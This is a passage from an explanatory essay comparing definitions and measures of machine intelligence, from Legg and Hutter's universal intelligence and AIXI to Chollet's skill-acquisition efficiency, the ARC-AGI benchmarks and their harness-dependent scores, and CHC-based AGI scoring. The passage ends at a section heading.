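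To measure simplicity they used *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A trillion zeros have low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. For an environment μ, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how μ behaves. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is then

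Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

The measure is a weighted sum of the agent's expected value in every computable environment, where the weight halves with each extra bit of the environment's complexity.

Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It gets a high value in the chess environment and very little anywhere else, and chess carries almost no weight. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, its weight is 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>−301</sup>. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learning program, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue.

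The reasoning behind that verdict, which many people will like, also applies to humans. Human brains are specialised for the information that human senses deliver, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning programs. If so, the measure has trouble meeting Carnap's requirement of similarity to ordinary use, since people are the standard example of intelligence.

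The formula also leaves out what goes on inside the agent. Block's lookup table would count as highly intelligent if it performed well across environments. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results. They reject Wang's condition of insufficient resources for a similar reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

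### AIXI, the best agent that nobody can build

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI, combining "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi). Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives each one a starting weight of 2<sup>−K</sup> and adjusts the weights according to how well each environment fits its observations so far. It then calculates the reward that every possible course of action would bring in each environment, and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

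AIXI scores highest on Υ because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the mathematics of AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the general result that an agent has maximal intelligence on this measure exactly when it does best on average under the chosen weights. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every input. To find the shortest program that produces some output, you could run all programs in order of length, but some will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. Running more programs for longer can improve your estimate, but you can't be sure that a shorter program still running won't eventually produce the output. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence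 Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". Even someone who knew every value of K couldn't carry out AIXI's remaining calculations, because there are far too many possible futures.

Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of statistical tests, somebody could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument, and it also counts against treating a benchmark as the definition of intelligence.

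The agent that does best on average across all environments can still do poorly on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it has a good deal of built-in knowledge about roads.

### How a change of computer reverses the ranking

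The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 2 and K = 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second, while agent B earns 0.9 and 0.1, so B has the higher weighted total. Another reference machine could make the first environment complicated and the second simple, and A could then score higher.

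| | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Υ with K = 2 and 5 | Υ with K = 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.244 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |

On the original machine, A scores 0.6/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.178, and B is the more intelligent agent. On the other machine, A scores more than four times as high as B, even though both agents behave the same as before.

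Switching universal machines can change the weights greatly, even though K is usually said to hardly depend on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other given a translation program, so switching adds at most the length of that program to K. But each extra bit of K halves a weight. In the example, three bits were enough to reverse the ranking. A translation program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, allows a weight to change by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

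Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that everyone used simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that there is no limit to how much the choice of machine can distort the rankings unless that choice is restricted.

A *prior* is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has observed anything. Leike and Hutter build a bad prior by picking any computable rule of behaviour and imagining an environment that acts normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. AIXI obeys the rule as long as it expects even a little reward for doing so. It never learns that the punishment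 is imaginary, because it would have to disobey to find out. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI can predict worse than a coin toss.

Leike and Hutter use this "dogmatic prior" to derive two results about the intelligence measure. An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as you like to the minimum when scored on another. Any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

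This problem is less severe for a pure predictor, because it receives the right answer after each guess, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can stop it from taking the action that would correct the prior.

To dismiss such a machine as contrived, someone has to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to do this by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine doesn't help much either, because we would have to choose the trusted machine.

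Leike and Hutter's proofs concern the worst case, so they leave open whether two ordinary programming languages would produce wildly different rankings of realistic agents. But the measure no longer avoids the problem that OpenAI and Microsoft faced, because people who want to use it must first agree on a reference machine, which amounts to agreeing on how much weight each environment gets.

### Whether simple environments should count for more

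Even if researchers agree on the machine, the formula assumes that simpler environments deserve extra weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject this assumption. People mean very different things by "simplicity", they argue, and they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find both simple and complex things in nature, such as particles that combine into galaxies and cells that combine into mammals.

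In their own field, for example, only 67.1% of the households approached for the main American labour survey responded in July 2025. Researchers often make the simplest assumption about the missing third, that they resemble the people who answered. Neither the assumption's simplicity nor a bigger survey with the same response rate would give more reason to believe it.

Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A decision-maker lists the possible environments and discards any action if another does better in some of them and at least as well in the rest. Several actions usually remain, and there is no single best way to choose among them. This method can't rank the two agents above, because B does better in the first environment and A in the second, so it is of little use to someone who wants a score.

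Legg and Hutter have a partial defence. Their formula gives "simplicity" an exact meaning, at least once someone has chosen the machine. It also keeps every hypothesis instead of only the simplest, so it avoids one of the habits Dominitz and Manski criticise in scientists. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable, because only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and weights with a finite total must therefore give very little to each very complex environment. But this argument doesn't show that each extra bit of program length should halve the weight, or which of the simpler environments should get the most.

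Some critics had argued from the "no free lunch" theorem that universal intelligence is impossible, because all methods perform equally well when averaged over all problems with equal weights. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. But this means the measure can rank agents only because it favors simpler environments. Dominitz and Manski are therefore right to object that nobody has shown that these weights match the environments agents actually face.

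### Goals as rewards, and the claim to be neutral

The formula treats every goal as a total of rewards. Legg and Hutter think that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, problem or test will fit this form, which is plausible for games. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, finds the fit much less clear for a system that generates pictures, which often has no well-defined environment, goal or reward. One could make it fit by treating the request as an observation, the picture as an action and a judge's rating as the reward, but the score would then measure how well the system pleases a judge whom somebody has to choose.

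A single total also implies that enough of one outcome can make up for a loss in another. It therefore cannot represent the goal of someone who refuses to accept any increase in the risk of a death in return for any amount of convenience. Dismissing that goal as unreasonable would be a judgement about goals, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

Legg and Hutter also admit that the physical universe doesn't provide rewards. In people, reward signals are internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. For their purposes, they treat this system as part of the environment. This keeps the model simple but leaves open where a real machine's goals come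 from.

They call their measure "unbiased" and say it doesn't depend on any subjective criteria, because computation isn't the product of a particular culture. Their own admission about reference machines weakens this claim, and so does their treatment of goals. The measure gives an environment that rewards poisoning a reservoir the same weight as an equally simple one that rewards cleaning it. Ignoring that difference is a choice about what matters, and Gardner and Stoddard had made a different one.

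The score depends on whether an agent pursues what the environment rewards, as well as on how good it is at getting it. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that plans as thoroughly as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest score of all. With a suitably symmetric reference machine, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, so the twin ranks below an agent that does no planning.

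One can defend the measure by comparing it to horsepower, which measures an engine's strength regardless of where the car is driven. Legg and Hutter argue similarly that a high score would indicate a powerful and flexible technology, whether or not we call it intelligence. This works as a defence of a measure of power, but it is a weaker defence of a definition of intelligence if, as some philosophers hold, calling something intelligent also evaluates it.

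### The anytime test

Legg and Hutter left building a practical test for later, but they sketched how it might work. A tester would generate random programs, treat them as environments, run the agent in each and weight the results by complexity. The tester would need a substitute for K, and they suggested Leonid Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. This makes the search finite, because the tester can give up on a program once its running time alone makes it more complex than the best one found so far.

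José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to calculate the difficulty of the letter puzzles in his *C-test*. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two sequences. People have taken the C-test with sensible results, but it only tests whether they can spot patterns. Nothing they do changes what happens next, whereas Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

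In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an *anytime test* to close this gap. It is adaptive, so the difficulty of later exercises depends on how the subject has done so far. An examiner can stop it at any moment. A short session should give a rough estimate and a longer one a better estimate, so the test is usable even though there are infinitely many environments and it can never cover them all. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), the aim was to measure apes, humans and machines in one practical way, which ordinary IQ tests couldn't do. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which Dowe and a colleague, Sanghi, wrote some simple programs that scored about as well on IQ tests as a person would.

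To be universal in this sense, a test must give every subject exactly the same task through an interface that suits the subject. For example, a chimpanzee might press coloured panels and receive fruit, while a program would exchange symbols and numbers. The prototype seems to have met this requirement, but *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes from the results that it "does not measure intelligence properly". A test can apply to every subject and still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

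### Universal definitions since 2025

Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them, with no reference to an agent, an environment or a reward. A system given some pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, is intelligent with respect to that style if, within a tolerance ε, a chosen group of judges can't tell its pictures from the originals. The Turing test is a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the judges are people, and Legg-Hutter intelligence is another, in which the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward.

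This definition handles image generators easily and doesn't rely on a measure of complexity that no one can compute. But instead of choosing a reference machine, someone has to choose concepts and judges. The definition also makes intelligence specific to each concept. Ng mentions pigeons that learned within a month to classify breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, so by this definition they are intelligent about slides and little else. To say which of two systems is more intelligent overall, someone would have to decide how much each concept counts, which brings back the problem of weights.

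The more serious difficulty is that the definition is too broad. Ng counts a species that reproduces itself as an expression of intelligence, and accepts systems that rely on memorisation. The formal definition does not require the new examples to differ from the old ones, so a photocopier meets it with a tolerance of zero. Ng deliberately leaves out how efficiently a system learns, which is central to François Chollet's alternative definition.

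Chen (2026) judges six existing definitions by Carnap's criteria and finds prediction the most promising, ahead of maximising rewards. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a person might foresee a flood perfectly and do nothing about it. The resulting "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Legg and Hutter's V combines these abilities in one score, so a low score could mean that an agent misread its environment or that it read the environment well and acted badly. Separating them would help an engineer see what to fix. The definition still needs a reward, because nobody can tell whether an agent has benefited without first deciding what is good for it.

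## Defining intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

Most tests of AI measure how skilled a system is, not how it acquired that skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill alone can't show intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task without making it better at an unknown one. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

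### Buying skill with knowledge and data

Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of that task. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, it will get that puzzle right every time, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. IBM's engineers did much the same with Deep Blue, on a far larger scale.

Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. A program could store situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. It would hardly generalise, but with enough recorded play it would master any video game, much as Block's table would master conversation. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could only play a version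 with 16 of the game's 100-odd characters. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

This explains why we are impressed when a person plays chess well but can conclude so little when a machine does. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. We can't infer that a machine has such abilities if it came to play well in some other way. If Chollet is right, skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a range of new tasks, so the people who saw no intelligence in Deep Blue had a point.

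### The measure, term by term

Chollet's measure gives credit for skill at unfamiliar tasks and divides it by the help the system had:

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks T that the evaluator cares about. The evaluator also chooses θ<sub>T</sub>, the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω<sub>T</sub>, the value of reaching it. C is one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that learns a task half the time gets half the credit.

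The other terms compare lengths of programs, using the same Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter's formula. Each is measured against the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* (P) are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. *Experience* (E) is the share that training supplies, counting at each step only information that is relevant and still new to the system. Repeated information therefore adds nothing to E once a system has learned it, but it keeps adding to E for a slow learner that has not. *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is the share that is still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets everything in training right. If that second program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, because the test required no adaptation.

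Suppose that three systems end up playing a new board game equally well, and that the shortest program that plays it this well is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner and a slow learner each start with 200 of those bits. Ten recorded practice games supply another 300, which leaves 500 to work out. The quick learner goes through the recordings once. The slow learner goes through them ten times and keeps missing things, so the useful information it receives, repeats included, comes to 1,800 bits. The third system arrives with the finished program installed. With value, skill and probability all set to 1, the scores are:

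| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Preloaded system | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tournament between the three would end in a draw, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one, and the preloaded system has no intelligence with respect to this game.

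This measure can't be computed exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. But it should be less sensitive than Legg and Hutter's to the choice of reference machine. Each extra bit of program length halves a weight in their formula, while this measure uses only ratios of program lengths, so adding 100 bits to a 100,000-bit program hardly matters. A sufficiently contrived machine could still distort the result.

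Chollet also openly chooses which tasks intelligence should cover, a choice Legg and Hutter tried to avoid. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and picks the tasks that matter to humans. He thinks universal intelligence is an unsound goal, because human minds are no better adapted to most conceivable tasks than human bodies are to most of the universe. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one.

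The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. A judge near retirement may learn new things more slowly than a trainee and still handle a hard case far more intelligently. Chollet's formula would treat her judgement as a skill she acquired long ago. He offers his definition as a useful goal for researchers, not as the one true definition.

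### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Since Chollet couldn't measure priors and experience, he tried to design a test that held them constant. He limited the priors to *Core Knowledge*, a theory from developmental psychology of what humans know from birth: that objects persist, that some objects are agents with goals, and how basic number and geometry work. He limited experience by making every task different and giving only a few examples of each.

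In the resulting test, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and produces the whole answer grid, including its height and width. It gets three tries and no partial credit, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

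Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the next version, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and carry out a plan. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

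| Version | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Three high-IQ people solved every task between them; about 30 seconds a task | About 20% in 2020; 97.5% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | More than 400 untrained people tested the tasks; about 300 seconds a task | 24% in the 2025 competition; 90.4% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten testers finished each game | Below 1% in March 2026; 62.7% or 99.9% in September |

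The early figures come from competitions and the later ones from the largest commercial models, so conditions differ somewhat within each row. The July figures are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner in 2020 searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, and making language models larger did little to help. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had gone from 0.43% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in three months and that the trend pointed to saturation by the end of the year, though saturation came sooner.

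ARC Prize scores each level of ARC-AGI-3 as (h/a)<sup>2</sup>, where h is the number of actions used by the median person who finished the level and a is the number used by the system. If the person took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that needs fewer actions than the person gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

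The choice of human baseline also matters. At launch, ARC Prize compared systems with the second-best of ten testers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By late April, it had switched to the median. The published scores had also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 moving from third place at 0.25% to first at 0.50%, though rankings based on such low scores mean little.

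ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tested each game finished every level. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and sent those that missed this threshold back to their designers. A typical person who tried all the selected games would fail some and score below 100%.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same figures at the end of October.

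The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model receives a separate request for each. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model has written. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of a long conversation.

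Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on where the extra ability comes from. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy for certain games, which is the kind of outside help Chollet warned about in 2019. By contrast, OpenAI didn't develop its memory settings for this benchmark, and any customer can use them. In July, OpenAI used them to raise GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.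 Chollet accepted such settings as long as companies report them along with the cost, and ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

The Standard scores are the right ones for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That gap reflects both a better model and a better harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

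Neither harness is quite right for comparing models with people. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, but the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. However, they had no notepad. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees but does not call Astra AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, all of which the real world lacks. ARC Prize also defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that can't learn a game people can learn falls short of that definition, but learning any number of games doesn't show that it could learn everything else. ARC Prize had said at launch that saturation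 would not prove AGI. That warning was easy to miss in the coverage, since Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a way to detect AGI's arrival.

### Adaptation with too little time, and the artificial scientist

Chollet's formula gives a system a lower score if it needs more information to learn a skill. It doesn't count time, computing power or energy, which he lists as possible additions. Wang includes such limits in his definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. For him, an intelligent system has limited processing capacity, must deal with tasks as they arrive, and can't restrict in advance what those tasks will be. With unlimited time, it could try everything and wouldn't need intelligence.

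Astra's results look less impressive under Wang's definition. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of its 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The games also wait for the player's next move, so there is no time pressure. But prices change quickly, and the definition doesn't specify how scarce resources have to be. It describes a way of working and doesn't provide a score, so it is more useful for designing systems than for ranking them.

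In a 2025 overview of the field, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also concluded that adaptation is the core of intelligence, and described AGI as an artificial scientist. This standard is more demanding than ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover a game's goal but a designer has already set one. A scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking, may spend years on one that has no answer, and often can't undo a failed experiment. Most people aren't scientists, so the standard may be too demanding for a machine that only has to match people in general. Still, ARC Prize is moving in the same direction, and is considering how to test "open-ended innovation" next.

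### Which priors a test may assume

In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Taken strictly, this rules out large language models, which start the test with knowledge from an enormous body of text. ARC-AGI-3 is scored by counting actions within a game, which doesn't correct for what a model learned beforehand. Astra's action counts are good evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience of that game. But they don't establish how efficiently it learns by Chollet's formula, which includes prior knowledge relevant to the task in the denominator.

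People also bring extra knowledge to the tests. ARC-AGI-3 excludes letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". But one of its public games gives the player three lives, an idea that the adults tested in San Francisco had very likely met before. Chollet conceded from the start that psychologists don't know exactly which knowledge is innate, or whether his tasks capture it.

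*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous year's competition, describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing tasks this way is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack, but it guarantees a low score at launch and excludes tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people. A low score therefore shows a gap in a machine's abilities but doesn't measure its overall intelligence.

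### Whether a test can stay new

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and ARC Prize believes the first two versions no longer qualify. While solving a task from ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC tasks use for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't solve this. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The secret tasks then resemble ones the model has trained on, so solving them requires little adaptation.

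Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, which its developers designed around the grids and trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. This specialised design and training gave the model skill at one set of puzzles, but much of that skill did not carry over to harder ones.

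ARC Prize responded in ARC-AGI-3 by deliberately making the secret games unlike the public ones. The designers also checked each game's novelty by asking whether one program could solve both that game and another while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. The public games serve only as a demonstration, and ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes scores on them.

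These measures can't stop a company from training on games of the same general kind. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder reports that the researcher Guanghan Ning then tested the model on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where its gain over its predecessor was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built on common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

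ARC Prize's remaining defence is to keep replacing the test, and it accepts that the gap it measures will keep changing. New versions counter the effects of practice, but they don't show that a high score predicts anything outside the test. Chollet listed this as a weakness in 2019, and admitted that his hopes for ARC might fail as earlier hopes for chess had. Astra's results give some reason to doubt that ARC scores predict wider ability. Its Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score on its broader Intelligence Index, according to TNW. One pair of models can't settle the question, and the index also rewards stored knowledge, which ARC deliberately excludes. To settle it, researchers would have to compare many systems' ARC scores with how quickly those systems learn unfamiliar work outside the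 test.

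## Defining general intelligence as a profile of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns one kind of game, and nobody yet knows how well the score predicts anything else. Psychologists had a similar problem measuring human intelligence, because no single puzzle captures everything people mean by the word, so they gave people many different tests and studied how the scores correlated. Some AI researchers now build on that work. They define general intelligence as the range of mental abilities that people have, and they want to test machines for each ability separately.

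### What factor analysis finds in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explains the pattern.

*Factor analysis* infers hidden quantities like *g* from the correlations between tests. Suppose thousands of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (imagining an object turned round). Vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.48 with rotation, and arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with rotation. A test's correlation with a factor is called its *loading*. If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation fit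 these figures exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives 40–60% as the typical share for real sets of human tests.

A single factor rarely explains all the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and general knowledge, for example, may correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict, and psychologists then add a factor for whatever else those two tests share. More than a century of such analyses led to the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (CHC), which arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what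 a person has learned) and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out the rule behind a series. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this scheme more or less closely.

The theory describes how people differ, and psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern. *g* may be a real capacity, such as the efficiency of a person's neurons, but the same correlations would appear if the tests drew on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or if developing one ability made it easier to develop others.

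### The well-educated adult as the standard

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They base this definition on people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They adapt ten domains from CHC theory, each worth 10% of a total *AGI Score*, and count a system that scores 100% as an AGI. They leave out physical skills and specialised job skills, and don't offer the score as a prediction of which work AI will take over.

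The table paraphrases one sample task from each domain and gives the points, out of ten, that two of OpenAI's models earned.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Which letter is missing from "do_r"? | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | How many pens does Janet have after buying several bags of them? | 4 | 10 |
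| On-the-spot reasoning | Does a shopper know that the crisps in the can she picked up are mouldy? | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put these nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of the draft I showed you yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as you can | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Which of these shapes is the first one rotated? | 0 | 4 |
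| Auditory processing | Which of these two notes is higher? | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as you can with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version scored GPT-5 at 58%, and some later work still uses that number. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores for only these two models, so 57% is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

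Neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage. A language model acquires its knowledge in training, and its internal numbers normally stay fixed after that. It can use the material in its *context window*, which is what it can take in at once, but it doesn't retain that material for the next conversation. Developers work around this by making the window large enough to hold an entire program's code, or by letting the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because very long windows take a lot of computing power and still fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

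The framework is a list of tasks with illustrative examples rather than a fixed dataset. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best available tests for each task. This makes the definition harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, and it can outlast any particular test. But two careful graders can also reach different totals, so the difference between 57% and 58% hardly matters.

CHC theory provides the list of abilities but not the weights. A psychologist who estimates *g* by factor analysis gives more weight to tests with high loadings, while Hendrycks and colleagues add up points, with two for calculus and one for planning. They weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, so hearing counts for as much as reasoning, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

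The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Sample questions ask for the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Many graduates would miss both, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

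### Nine full marks and a zero

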